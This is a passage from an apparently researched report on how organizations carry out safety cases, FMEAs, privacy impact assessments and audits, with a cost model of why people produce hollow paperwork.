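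BAE knew the Nimrod's design, but outsourcing the safety case to it left out the people who knew best how the old aircraft behaved in service. In a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that nobody who operated or maintained the Nimrods at their home base had been involved in the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. He also said that consultants working on military safety cases in general wrote long documents partly to justify their invoices, and tended to tell customers what they wanted to hear, that the equipment was safe.

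These problems were already known from the railways. After a fatal train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, an inquiry had heard that railway companies relied too much on outsiders to write their safety cases, and that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice. An auditor who followed only the paper trail for the Nimrod would have found a finished report that three organizations had been involved in.

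Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. This is more convincing than most claims made in hindsight, because BAE had already written the hazard down. The ministry could have found it without a better method if somebody had asked why so many entries were still open.

### What the analyses catch

Even so, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and wanted the ministry to keep using them. The review recommended that the ministry write them itself, make them short and give maintainers and operators a major role. It also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of arguing that the aircraft was safe.

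Formal analysis can show a team where to concentrate. In *Risk analysis of the Unity 1.5T MR-Linac adapt-to-shape workflow*, a radiotherapy team listed 264 possible failures and ranked 82 as high-risk. More than half of the 82 were in a single step, in which staff redraw the outlines of the tumor and organs on that day's image. One of the Finnish teams analyzed a new digital application for patients and proposed letting all employees see incoming messages. The project's managers later used that analysis in their meetings. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has done hundreds of analyses with its own version of FMEA, and PSQH's *Healthcare FMEA in the Veterans Health Administration* (2009) calls it an invaluable tool there.

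There is much less evidence that patients come to less harm as a result. Färlin-Helin and colleagues planned 52 corrective actions but did not report whether anyone carried them out. In the 56 studies that Shebl reviewed, only ten teams recalculated their priority numbers after making changes. Even a lower number would only show that the team felt less worried.

Disagreement between teams is a serious problem for the ranking, but it can make the list more complete. The two London teams found about 50 failures each, with 17 in common, so together they found about 83. If both had found the same 50, the second team would have added nothing. If the teams worked independently and every failure was equally easy to find, there were roughly 147 failures in all (50 × 50 ÷ 17). One team would then have found about a third of them, and both teams together 56%. That is close to the share of reported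 incidents that the teams had anticipated (13 of 22, or 59%), though this may be a coincidence. Some failures are surely harder to find than others, so the true total is probably higher.

Some hospitals use such differences deliberately. In *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis*, a hospital about to offer home dialysis worked with one that had offered it for years, so it could draw on that hospital's experience. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that different ways of combining people's scores ranked failures differently. They preferred discussion to averaging because discussion brings out why people disagree.

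Dean Franklin and colleagues would have FMEA teams keep mapping the process together but stop using the numbers to set priorities. Their own test supports keeping the mapping, since both London teams' maps matched what a researcher saw on the wards. Shebl and colleagues also suggest that teams consult audits and incident reports instead of relying only on their own experience. On the assumptions above, a third team would have raised the share of failures found from 56% to about 71% and taken another 42 person-hours. Reading the trust's 22 incident reports would have taken far less time and turned up the omitted doses.

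## What happened when privacy impact assessments became a legal duty?

Organizations that handle personal data often have a legal duty to assess risks, as employers in the EU do. The evidence on how they meet this duty is better than the evidence on employers, because a regulator has read a sample of the finished documents.

### The American and European duties

In the United States, section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires a federal agency to do a PIA before it develops or buys information technology that handles data about identifiable people. The agency must also do one before it starts a new electronic collection of people's contact details that asks the same questions of ten or more people outside the government. It has to explain what data it will collect and why, how it will use, secure and share the data, and what notice and choice people will have. Its chief information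 officer or an equivalent official must review the PIA, but no independent regulator has to approve it. The agency must publish the PIA if practicable.

In the EU, Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA in advance, but only for uses of data that are likely to be high-risk. Three kinds of use always qualify:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, such as profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
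- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health or criminal records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

For everything else, organizations rely on threshold tests and on lists that national regulators publish.

A DPIA must describe the planned use of data and its purposes, assess whether that use is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. The organization must take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate". If the risk would still be high after the planned measures, the organization must consult the regulator under Article 36 before it starts. The regulator then has eight weeks to respond, or 14 in complex cases, and can forbid the project. A company that skips a required DPIA can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide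 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Organizations judge for themselves whether they need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and whether the regulator needs to see it. The regulator normally sees a DPIA only when the organization concludes that its own safeguards don't reduce the risk enough, unless the regulator investigates or national law requires consultation. An organization that rates the remaining risk one level lower can start processing the data immediately.

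### What EU institutions produced

The EU's own institutions follow a parallel regulation with the same requirements. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) reports the second survey on DPIAs by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The EDPS sent questions to 72 institutions and asked most of them for their last two DPIAs in which they had decided not to consult it. It asked the Commission, the Parliament and the Council's secretariat for ten each. It could have received 168 documents but received 79.

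The institutions had carried out 242 DPIAs since 2018, whereas the EDPS had found only 17 finished ones in 2020. But three institutions had done more than 20 each, while 41 had done one or none. One slide lists 31 institutions as never having carried out a DPIA, but the conclusions add "or none covered by our request", so the 31 could include an institution that had consulted the EDPS about its only DPIA.

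An institution without a DPIA hasn't necessarily broken the law, because a small agency may have no high-risk uses of data. But it has to check to know that, and only 12 institutions said they routinely ran a threshold test on every new use of personal data.

The EDPS then looked at what the 79 DPIAs contained.

| What the DPIA should show | DPIAs that showed it (of 79) |
|---|---|
| The required minimum on necessity and proportionality | 64 |
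| An adequate assessment of risks to people's rights and freedoms | 42 |
| Some input from the data protection officer | 45 |
| The officer's advice on whether to consult the EDPS | 26 |
| Consultation of representatives of the people affected | 3 |

The 37 DPIAs that fell short on rights and freedoms missed the main purpose of the exercise. Some covered the wrong risks, which García Sánchez blames on overreliance on information security methods. Suppose an agency buys software that scores its employees' performance. A security analysis would cover a hacker stealing the scores, but not an employee losing a promotion because of an unfair score, which can happen even when the software works as intended.

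The low number for consultation is harder to interpret, since the law requires it only where appropriate. The last three rows also count only what people wrote in the assessments. A data protection officer may have given good advice that nobody recorded, just as nurses in Copenhagen left boxes blank for checks the team had done. But institutions did not always give the officers' advice much weight, and in some cases they overruled it.

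Poor templates caused some of the failures. Of the institutions surveyed, 39 used the EDPS's own template and 32 used others. Some templates made it hard to enter risks unrelated to information security. Others had no place for the results of the threshold test, so an institution could identify a risk at the start and then overlook it in the full assessment. According to the survey, "bad templates invariably make for bad DPIAs", but good ones don't guarantee good DPIAs.

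Most institutions gave their risks numerical scores, but many DPIAs did not explain the basis for the scores. The London hospital teams showed how much such scores depend on who is on the team. In a DPIA, the score also affects whether the regulator gets involved. Several institutions told the EDPS that they had never consulted it because their safeguards had always reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The EDPS had expected few consultations, but "definitely more than the ones received".

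Some of those safeguards lacked detail. One DPIA referred to "possible measures" without naming any, and García Sánchez warns institutions against simply copying their service providers' documentation. Some institutions in the sample concluded that consultation was unnecessary without the reasoning to support it. The EDPS did not rescore the risks, so the sample can't show how often institutions wrongly avoided consultation.

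Some institutions hired outsiders to do their DPIAs. All the good practices the EDPS identified came from DPIAs that were not outsourced. This fits the case of Nimrod, whose safety case was outsourced. But it is weak evidence on its own, because the survey doesn't show how many DPIAs were outsourced. If only a few were, the lack of good examples among them could be chance.

The best results came from checklists with full written instructions, examples and counterexamples, rather than spreadsheets, especially when authors had to give a reason for each box they ticked. That requirement probably makes careless ticking slower and easier to spot. But institutions chose their own forms, and those with a conscientious data protection officer may have chosen better ones.

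Other organizations probably do no better on average. Every EU institution must have a data protection officer, and 70 of the 72 said they used the EDPS's guidance. Many private companies have neither an officer nor a regulator that gives them this much attention.

### What practitioners say about the work

The EDPS survey describes finished documents but reveals little about how people produced them. Three small studies asked practitioners directly:

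- Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, surveyed people who had taken part in DPIAs and got 29 usable responses in the spring of 2025. Most worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees.
- Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten (2023), in *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment*, compared focus groups of privacy professionals held four months before the GDPR took effect and 18 months after.
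- Khedkar, Schlichtig and colleagues, in *Between Law and Code*, interviewed 16 data protection officers, lawyers and researchers in 2025.

All three studies recruited people with a professional interest in privacy, who are probably more diligent than average. The scoping review by Iwaya and colleagues adds older studies, but many of them are also small.

Respondents to the Hansen survey could name up to three main challenges. Of 29 respondents, 23 named the complexity of the data processing, 17 named lack of time, and only four named lack of budget. All four people with one or two years' experience named lack of time, so practice may make the work faster. In the focus groups, practitioners still found DPIAs too complicated and slow after the GDPR took effect. One said an assessment could take five minutes or five hours, depending on the case. A consultant got up to 80% of people to complete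 a voluntary survey by keeping it to 15 minutes, but completion rates don't show how carefully people thought about their answers.

Lack of time can also be an excuse. Iwaya and colleagues cite a practitioner at Siemens who listed the usual arguments against doing a PIA. People said they lacked resources and expected delays and extra costs, but they also said it was unnecessary.

Only seven of Hansen's 29 respondents named a lack of expertise as a main challenge. Seventeen rated their organization's DPIAs as good or very good, and one rated them as poor. The EDPS was much more critical of the documents it read. The two results don't contradict each other, because they cover different organizations, but people who confuse privacy with security may not notice what their DPIAs are missing. Iwaya and colleagues found the same confusion in the earlier literature, and a tendency to assess risks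 to the organization instead of risks to its customers.

The focus groups said that privacy professionals are rarely trained in risk assessment and find it especially hard to estimate how likely a harm is. One consultant called the result "a level of finger in the wind". Participants in the study by Zarrabi and colleagues suggested pooling data on breaches across organizations to give assessors a basis for their estimates. This would help them estimate the likelihood of leaks and thefts, but not of harms from systems that work as intended, because nobody reports those as breaches.

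Knowledge is also split between people who don't understand each other. A data protection lawyer told Khedkar and colleagues that developers and lawyers "are in two completely different worlds". At this lawyer's organization, the legal team asks the cybersecurity team whether it is happy with the safeguards and accepts a yes without checking the technical work. Outside suppliers are even less involved. In the Hansen survey, 25 of 29 respondents said their organizations asked external data processors for information, but only four had one on the DPIA team.

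Practitioners complained less about unclear law than about guidance that didn't help them apply it. Only four of Hansen's respondents cited unclear legal requirements as a problem. In the focus groups, practitioners found manuals and templates more useful for demonstrating compliance than for working out how to protect people. A consultant who worked with schools found the UK regulator's templates too basic and too manual. Yet earlier studies that Iwaya and colleagues reviewed include complaints that PIA methods were "too onerous" and "too dense and complex". These complaints are compatible, because a form can take a long time to complete and still not help with the hard questions.

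The interviews provide the clearest evidence that privacy staff are involved too late. They should start before the organization begins using the data, but the same lawyer said that in practice people involve them later. Another lawyer told Khedkar and colleagues that "most GDPR is an afterthought". By then the design is fixed and the money spent, so even a good recommendation is expensive to follow. The Hansen survey has no data on this because late involvement was not among the challenges it listed.

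Starting early also has a drawback. A consultant in the focus groups pointed out that the questions have to make sense to people who haven't yet done the detailed design. An early assessment can influence the project more but is based on less information, which is a good reason to revisit it. In the Hansen survey, 17 of 29 respondents said their organizations reviewed a DPIA when the process it covered changed, and two said they never reviewed one.

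Some people also try to avoid the assessment. A manager who advises clients told Khedkar and colleagues that the owners of an application usually have to trigger the DPIA themselves, and that many "just mark everything as low risk" so that it never reaches a data protection officer. Another interviewee said that some people know their plans are wrong and hope the officer will be lenient. These are two people's impressions, so they don't show how common the behavior is. But a regulator that collects finished DPIAs would never see the projects whose owners had avoided one.

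Consultants have their own reasons to be lenient. Practitioners cited by Iwaya and colleagues said that both consultants and in-house assessors depend on people who would prefer good news for their living. Some clients resisted recommendations and pressed for wording that would hide the main problems from critics. Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint about the consultants who wrote military safety cases.

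The reviewed studies also describe benefits. Project teams had to justify why they needed each piece of data, and they could fix some problems cheaply because they found them early. But the literature lacks evidence that PIAs reduce harm to people. Most of the 28 qualitative studies did not explain how the researchers analyzed their data, and Iwaya and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of PIAs remains in dispute.

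### One American law, two agencies

Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* compares how two US agencies carried out their duty to assess privacy impacts under the E-Government Act. Both agencies planned to use radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips, which a reader can scan without contact. The State Department wanted to put them in passports, and the Department of Homeland Security wanted to put them in the entry forms that foreign visitors carry. In both cases, a stranger with a reader might be able to identify or track people without their knowledge.

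Homeland Security examined such risks seriously in its PIA, but the State Department's PIA was cursory. Members of the public raised the problem it should have found after the department published its passport plan in 2005. More than 98% of the 2,335 public comments were negative. The department then made its passports safer by adding shielding to the cover and a lock that opens only after an official has scanned the printed page.

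Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference to each agency's staff and the outside scrutiny it faced. Congress had required Homeland Security to have a senior privacy officer, who reported to the head of the department and sent an annual report to Congress. The first officer built a staff of privacy specialists, some of whom worked inside the programs they assessed. An advisory committee of outside experts also publicly examined the use of RFID. The State Department had no privacy office of similar standing.

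They argue more broadly that privacy is a secondary goal for both agencies. Officials responsible for border security will put that first, and they take a political risk if they slow a program down to protect privacy. Unless someone has the expertise, the independence and the job of pressing for privacy, an agency can satisfy the law with a PIA that changes its plans as little as possible.

Both agencies were subject to the same law and used the same technology, so neither the wording of the duty nor the difficulty of RFID can explain why one did better. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of incentives from that of staffing. The privacy office gave Homeland Security officials a reason to take the PIA seriously, but it also supplied staff who had the time and skill to do it. The comparison also covers only two programs, and Homeland Security may have been unusually careful because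 it was a new department that many in Congress distrusted.

Homeland Security's strong privacy office did not guarantee good assessments throughout the department either. *APA Comments*, a submission by EPIC, lists Homeland Security, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration among the agencies that failed to meet the requirement. EPIC is an American privacy advocacy group that has tried to force agencies to conduct PIAs.

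### The Dutch government and Microsoft Office

An assessment commissioned by the Dutch government led Microsoft to change its software and its contracts. In 2018 the Ministry of Justice and Security, which negotiated with Microsoft for the central government, hired the consultancy Privacy Company to do a DPIA of Microsoft Office. The government used the software on about 300,000 workstations.

The consultants tested the software instead of relying on Microsoft's description. They found that Office sent Microsoft data about 23,000 to 25,000 kinds of events, such as a user opening a program or using a particular function. Between 20 and 30 Microsoft engineering teams worked with the data, some of which included content such as email subject lines. Microsoft had not properly told users about the collection, and users could not switch it off.

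The government published the assessment and negotiated with Microsoft, which added settings that let administrators reduce the flow of data and a tool that shows users what the software sends. Under a new contract in 2019, Microsoft agreed that it handled the data on the government's behalf and could use it only to provide and improve the service, keep it up to date and keep it secure. A second assessment that summer found that these changes had dealt with the high risks in the desktop programs but not those in the mobile apps and browser version. In November 2019, Microsoft announced similar terms for its business and public-sector customers worldwide.

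The contract also settled each party's responsibilities. Iwaya and colleagues cite an article by Nas, who worked on the assessment, about how hard it is for organizations that depend on global suppliers to work out who is legally responsible for each use of data.

This DPIA was done very late, after the government had been using Office for years, and an outside firm wrote it. Both features usually go with poor DPIAs. But a late start apparently does less damage when the customer can still renegotiate, and outsourcing may do less when the customer wants to know the findings and intends to use them.

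The government's bargaining power surely mattered too, and Microsoft had other reasons to improve its terms, since the GDPR had just taken effect. But without the tests, the Dutch negotiators would not have known what to ask for. A single town or hospital running the same tests would have had much less chance of changing the contract, but it can build on a central assessment and add only what is specific to its own use. This depends on organizations sharing their work, and in the Hansen survey only two of 29 respondents said their organizations published DPIAs, while 12 said they shared them on request. Reuse can also become a shortcut. Two EU institutions told the EDPS that they had not consulted it separately because they were relying on other institutions' DPIAs.

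### A common European template

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published a draft form for data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) in April 2026, almost eight years after the GDPR took effect. Privacy professionals quoted in PPC Land's *EDPB's first ever DPIA template finally lands but experts want more* (2026) called the delay "mind boggling". According to *EDPB Publishes Draft DPIA Template For Public Consultation* (Liebermann, 2026), organizations don't have to use the form and may choose their own method of analysis. The form's advantage is that every EU authority should readily accept it.

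Much of the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) addresses failures that the EDPS had found in its survey. Organizations must define their scales for likelihood and severity, and discuss whether each risk is acceptable. They must also record the data protection officer's advice and how they acted on it, and explain why if they did not consult the people affected. At the end, they must reject the project, approve it, approve it on stated conditions, or consult the regulator.

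The form also has separate tables for risks from accidents or attacks and for risks from the project as designed. EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) describes design risks as those that exist even if everything works as planned and everyone follows the rules. An author who considers only hackers will now see that the table for these risks is empty. For each safeguard, the author must mark whether it is planned, partially implemented or implemented, and the explainer reserves "implemented" for measures that demonstrably work in practice. This field might have exposed the unused controls on the Take 5 cards.

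All this makes the form long. Before authors reach the risks to people, they have to fill in 16 rows on compliance with GDPR requirements, each covering the measures, how well they work and their status. More rows follow for design and security. The EDPB acknowledges some redundancy between sections but says it helps make sure that authors address each mandatory element explicitly. It also says the form will save time, which seems hard to reconcile with entering the same facts more than once. The extra work may still be worthwhile for deployers of AI systems, who can draw on a DPIA when they prepare a FRIA.

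Data protection officers from six EU bodies, including the Parliament, the Council and the European Medicines Agency, criticized the draft template in a *Response to the Public Consultation of the European Data Protection Board* (2026). They wanted assessors to enter each risk only once, with its treatment in the same place. They also objected that the template left the risk scales undefined and gave too few practical examples. They argued that scores were unlikely to lead to effective safeguards unless the form at least pointed to established scoring methods. The criticism is fair because an organization that must invent its own scale can choose one that makes its project look safe.

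The officers also proposed more pointed questions. The draft has a single box where authors justify the need for the project, with links to longer guidance. The officers would ask which alternatives to using personal data the organization considered and why it rejected them. The EDPS survey supports this approach, since forms that required specific reasons did best. A determined author can still invent an alternative and dismiss it, but a reader who knows the project has a better chance of noticing.

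The officers also objected to the list of reasons for doing a DPIA, near the start of the form. Organizations already have to document their threshold tests elsewhere, so the officers expected duplicate work. The list also can't catch project owners who mark everything as low risk, because they never open the form. According to Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, a proposed EU law, the Digital Omnibus, would create a single EU-wide list of activities that do and do not require a DPIA, and could make a common template mandatory. A clear list would leave these owners less room to decide that their own project doesn't need a DPIA, although they would still describe what the project does.

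## How much of the failure comes from workload and how much from incentives?

Privacy staff complained that DPIAs take too long and that some project owners dodge them. A shorter form would help overworked assessors a good deal but would do little to stop owners from dodging the assessment. Both kinds of complaint also come up in surgery, aviation and construction, often about the same procedure.

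### Six explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The procedure takes too much effort | People do short procedures properly and long ones badly |
| People can't work out how to do it | Sincere work with wrong or vague answers, which improves with examples and expert help |
| They see no benefit | The same people take more care when a job seems dangerous or unfamiliar |
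| Deadlines win | Quality drops when time is short and recovers afterwards |
| The record protects against blame | People write records that nobody asked for, mostly before risky jobs or after accidents |
| Inspectors check only that a document exists | Records look nearly perfect, and the work improves only when somebody looks at the work |

Effort and poor usability are workload problems that come from the procedure itself, while blame and inspection are incentives. Deadlines and a lack of visible benefit involve both. A deadline limits the time available for an assessment, for example, but people put the deadline first because they expect more trouble from a late project than from a poor assessment.

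A nurse may tick the sign-out box without holding the sign-out for several reasons at once. The nurse may be busy, doubt that the items matter, and know that nobody will compare the record with what happened.

### A model of the choice

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the causes interact. An organization that has to do an assessment can skip it, fill in the form without doing the work, or do it properly. The model assumes the organization chooses the option with the smallest burden, measured in hours of staff time.

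- Skipping costs sF, the chance that someone catches the omission (s) times the penalty (F).
- Hollow completion costs c + hF, the time it takes to fill in the form (c) plus the chance that someone notices it is hollow (h) times the penalty.
- A real assessment costs r − v, the effort it takes (r) minus what it is worth to the organization itself (v).

Suppose the penalty is equivalent to 200 hours of work and the form takes two hours to fill in. Suppose also that a real assessment takes 40 hours and is worth 10 hours of work to the organization.

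| Conditions | Skip | Hollow | Real | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks (s = 0, h = 0) | 0 | 2 | 30 | Skip |
| Inspectors check that the form exists (s = 0.2, h = 0) | 40 | 2 | 30 | Hollow |
| Inspectors also check the substance (s = 0.2, h = 0.2) | 40 | 42 | 30 | Real |
| Form check only, half the work (h = 0, r = 20) | 40 | 2 | 10 | Hollow |
| Slight check of substance, full work (h = 0.05, r = 40) | 40 | 12 | 30 | Hollow |
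| Slight check of substance, half the work (h = 0.05, r = 20) | 40 | 12 | 10 | Real |

The organization skips the assessment when no one checks. Once inspectors ask for the form, it spends two hours filling one in. It does a real assessment only when inspectors are also fairly likely to notice that a form was filled in without one.

If nobody examines the substance of an assessment, halving the work doesn't change whether the organization does a real one. The organization prefers a real assessment to a hollow one when r − v < c + hF. Without examination, h is zero, so r has to be below c + v, which is 12 hours here. Getting there would mean cutting the work by more than 70%.

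But when an assessment takes less work, inspectors don't have to catch as many hollow forms. They have to catch more than 14% with a 40-hour assessment, because (40 − 10 − 2) ÷ 200 = 0.14, but only more than 4% with a 20-hour one. In the last three rows of the table, halving the work fails on its own, and so does a 5% chance of detection, but together they succeed. In such a case, the failure can't be divided into a share from workload and a share from incentives, because fixing either one alone would have achieved nothing.

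The model can also include protection against blame. Suppose a record gives the people who write it reassurance worth five hours of work to them, whether it is a hollow form or a real assessment. With no checks, the net burden is then −3 hours for a hollow form, 0 for skipping and 25 for a real assessment, so the hollow form is their best option. This would explain why one construction crew filled in Take 5 cards while the site banned them.

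A deadline can lead an organization to skip a safety assessment even when enforcement is good. Suppose that every hour of staff time counts triple just before a launch, and that inspectors catch 20% of both missing and hollow forms. The burden of skipping is still equivalent to 40 hours, but that of a hollow form is now 46 and that of a real assessment 110, so the organization skips the assessment. A month earlier, under the same inspectors, it would have done a real one.

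The model assumes that anyone who puts in the effort produces a sound assessment, but a person who confuses privacy with information security can spend all 40 hours and still miss the main harm. It also treats the organization as a single decision-maker. In practice, a project manager puts in the hours, the organization pays the fine, and most of the benefit goes to patients or job applicants who have no say. The model also leaves out conscience, habit, professional pride, and the option of doing the work without recording it, as some surgical teams in Copenhagen did.

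### Why people break procedures

*Working to rule, or working safely?*, Andrew Hale and David Borys's review of research on workplace rules since 1986, describes two main views of rule-breaking. In the top-down view, experts write rules that cover every situation, and a worker who departs from them is misbehaving. In the bottom-up view, rules never quite fit the job, and competence is largely knowing how to adapt them. Managers who hold the top-down view will supervise and punish, which helps only if incentives are the problem. The second part of the review draws on both views and emphasizes monitoring how people use the rules and adapting the ones that don't work.

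Decent evidence suggests that most rule-breakers are not simply careless. In *Bending the rules*, Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues (2016) name four factors that predict well whether people will bend rules: expecting to have to bend them to get the work done, feeling skilled enough to manage without them, seeing opportunities for shortcuts, and planning the job so badly that they must improvise. The first and last suggest that the work is hard to do while following the rules, and fear of getting caught is not among the four. But the expectation may partly result from rule-bending, since someone who bends rules every week will expect to do it next week.

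*When good workers ignore the rules*, published by the government of Alberta, also argues that most workers who deliberately break procedures care about safety. It attributes much of the problem to the procedures, the training, the work environment, and pressure from operations and peers. It cites observations that workers deliberately broke procedures in nearly half of day-to-day operations, even in the most reliable organizations. Those who did were also two to three times as likely to make unintentional errors. Breaking procedures may lead to errors, or overload may cause both.

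James Reason's chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-based Behaviour* says that people who violate rules usually do so deliberately, but without intending the accident that occasionally follows. *Rule Breaking in Organizations*, Gill's review of research across the social sciences, distinguishes four types of explanation for rule breaking, and self-interest is only one of them.

None of this rules out incentives, because well-meaning people respond to them too. If a supervisor praises speed and never asks about the hazard analysis, a conscientious worker will conclude that speed matters more. Much of this research also concerns rules for doing a job, such as how to lift a load, rather than risk assessments. A worker who adapts a lifting procedure may be solving a real problem with the load, but inventing answers on a risk assessment only satisfies the demand for a completed form.

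Erik Hollnagel's *The ETTO Principle* (2009) gives a more general explanation, the "efficiency–thoroughness trade-off". People never have enough time and information to be fully thorough, so they constantly judge how much checking is enough, using rules of thumb such as "it looks fine" or "someone else will check it later". Hollnagel stresses that these shortcuts are a normal part of successful work, that they usually turn out well, and that people call them negligence only after an accident. QinetiQ's signature on the unread Nimrod reports fits this explanation, because three organizations each had reason to think that another had checked.

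The principle that people trade thoroughness for efficiency is hard to test because it fits almost any shortcut after the fact. It becomes testable if it predicts when people will be thorough, and the evidence on this is mixed. Surgical teams in Geneva confirmed more items in high-risk operations, as the principle would suggest. But Dismukes and Berman did not find significantly more departures from procedure on flights that were running late, when the pressure to be efficient should have been greatest. The principle also doesn't separate workload from incentives. Tight schedules and rewards for speed both push people toward efficiency, so observing the trade-off doesn't show which one caused it.

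*Should We Cut the Cards?* argues that simplifying the Take 5 cards would not solve the problem, even though time was the workers' most common complaint. The cards were good at shielding people from blame and making them look careful, and both call for as much documentation as possible. When the site took the cards away, some workers wrote more on other paperwork, such as permits, which they would not have done if effort had been the whole problem.

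Incentives may also explain who defends the cards. The strongest believers had jobs that involved demonstrating safety to others, and they rarely saw how workers used the cards. *Should We Cut the Cards?* adds, more tentatively, that a reputation for diligent paperwork may help a construction worker become a safety adviser, one of the few ways out of a physically demanding job.

### What safety audits correct

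*Audit masquerade* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examined one large organization's internal safety audit reports to see whether the audits dealt with hazards or with paperwork. Ben Hutchinson told Kell, in *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, that the auditors were good at establishing that a plan existed and that somebody had signed it recently. But even audits meant to cover the most critical risks almost never dealt directly with the source of harm. For example, auditors examined the vehicle management plan where vehicles could crush people, and the permit for working at height where people could fall. Their recommendations were often superficial.

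In the model's terms, these audits had a high s and an h close to zero, which makes hollow completion the most attractive choice. But the study covers only one organization, and audit reports may omit problems that an auditor pointed out on site and someone fixed the same day. Some auditors told Hutchinson that observing the work is a job for inspections, not audits. That division is reasonable if the inspections take place and executives know that the audits don't include observing the work. Hutchinson suggests asking a company's board what it thinks its audits test.

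Kell, who used to run a construction company, describes staff at one of its sites proudly showing their folders of safety paperwork while the edge of a raised deck outside had no handrail. An auditor who saw only the folders could have given that site full marks. A paper audit can also make work look worse than it is. In *It's all about ticks*, Bail analyzed focus groups with 94 Australian nurses, who pointed out that failing a documentation audit doesn't mean they have failed the patient.

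Auditors know that companies prepare for them. In interviews for a later study, they told Hutchinson about sites that stopped work on the day of the audit or chose what the auditor would see. They sometimes had to accept evidence that technically met the requirement although they suspected something was wrong. They also said they had too little time, perhaps two days at a place they didn't know well. Reading a plan takes an hour, but finding out whether anyone follows it can take days, so h may be low because of the auditors' workload.

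It is harder to establish whether better audits would prevent accidents. Hutchinson went through thousands of accident reports for *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (2024), written with Dekker and Rae, and found only 58 that used the word "audit". Either audits rarely mattered or investigators rarely asked about them, and the reports don't show which.

Paperwork can also satisfy demands that don't come from inspectors. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) describes documents that serve to get work past an obstacle. For example, a builder may have to send the client an emergency plan before work can start. The builder can't skip the plan, so s is 1 in the model. But the client may only want to receive it, and the builder can satisfy that demand without getting any better at handling an emergency.

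Such a document can make people less safe if they trust it. Before an explosion killed 29 people at New Zealand's Pike River coal mine in 2010, the mine had a ventilation plan that seemed to follow the best international standards. Hutchinson says the plan could not achieve its stated aims in practice, but managers who believed in it had less reason to worry about gas.

Stronger penalties don't necessarily help, because they also increase what people lose by being honest. Transparentem's *Audit Deception* describes factories whose buyers send auditors to check working conditions. A factory that reveals violations can lose the buyer, so some factories deceive the auditors. The cost model makes higher penalties look harmless because it assumes that nobody is punished for a real assessment, but in these factories a truthful record can cost more than any other option.

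Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. In a field experiment, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

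This is the strongest evidence that incentives cause hollow assessments, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. But it does not completely isolate the effect of incentives, because the central fund also paid auditors enough to cover proper measurement, which the old fees often did not.

### Decoupling, and courts that accept the form

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that organizations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. An organization without a safety plan looks irresponsible and may lose customers, funding or legal protection. But following every such structure to the letter would interfere with the work, so the organization keeps the structure for show while people work as before. This separation, called decoupling, lasts because everyone avoids looking closely and assumes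 that everyone else is acting in good faith.

On this account, a shorter form would change little, because organizations benefit from having the form whether or not they use it. More inspection should help, but Bromley and Powell expect it to replace some policy–practice gaps with means–ends gaps, because closely monitored organizations actually carry out their policies, even those that have little connection with their goals. The cost model leaves out this possibility because it covers only whether an organization does a real assessment.

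Lauren Edelman's research explains why even a court may accept formal compliance measures without checking whether they work. The United States banned employment discrimination in 1964 without specifying what employers had to do to comply. Edelman (1992), in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, argued that employers responded by creating visible measures, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Personnel managers promoted these as good practice, and they spread. Judges and regulators eventually came to treat them as signs of compliance, so the employers the law was meant to control helped decide what it required.

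*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges became more likely over time to infer from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated, especially when the plaintiff had little power. In the cost model, this keeps h near zero, and if a hollow policy also protects the employer when somebody is harmed, it has a value that no saving in effort can match.

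An important limit of the study is that court opinions show how judges reasoned but not whether the employers had discriminated, and some of the policies that judges trusted may have deserved that trust. Courts also don't always accept paperwork at face value. Hutchinson has read many coroners' reports on workplace deaths and calls them "absolutely scathing" about documents that workers signed without reading and training that left out the main hazards.

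These observations are compatible, because a coroner investigates after a death, when the missing precaution is obvious. Discrimination and unfair scores are much harder to see. The threat of harsh criticism from a coroner may also be too remote to change behavior beforehand. In the model, if a hollow assessment is discovered only after a serious accident, and the chance of one is 1%, the threat adds only two hours to the hollow assessment's expected time. The penalty would have to exceed 2,800 hours, 14 times the original figure, before the real assessment took less expected time.

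### When paperwork gains substance

But even a procedure adopted for show brings in people and routines that can change the organization. Somebody has to run the equal-opportunity office or maintain the risk register, and that person may believe in the job, know the law, and have a career that depends on the procedure mattering.

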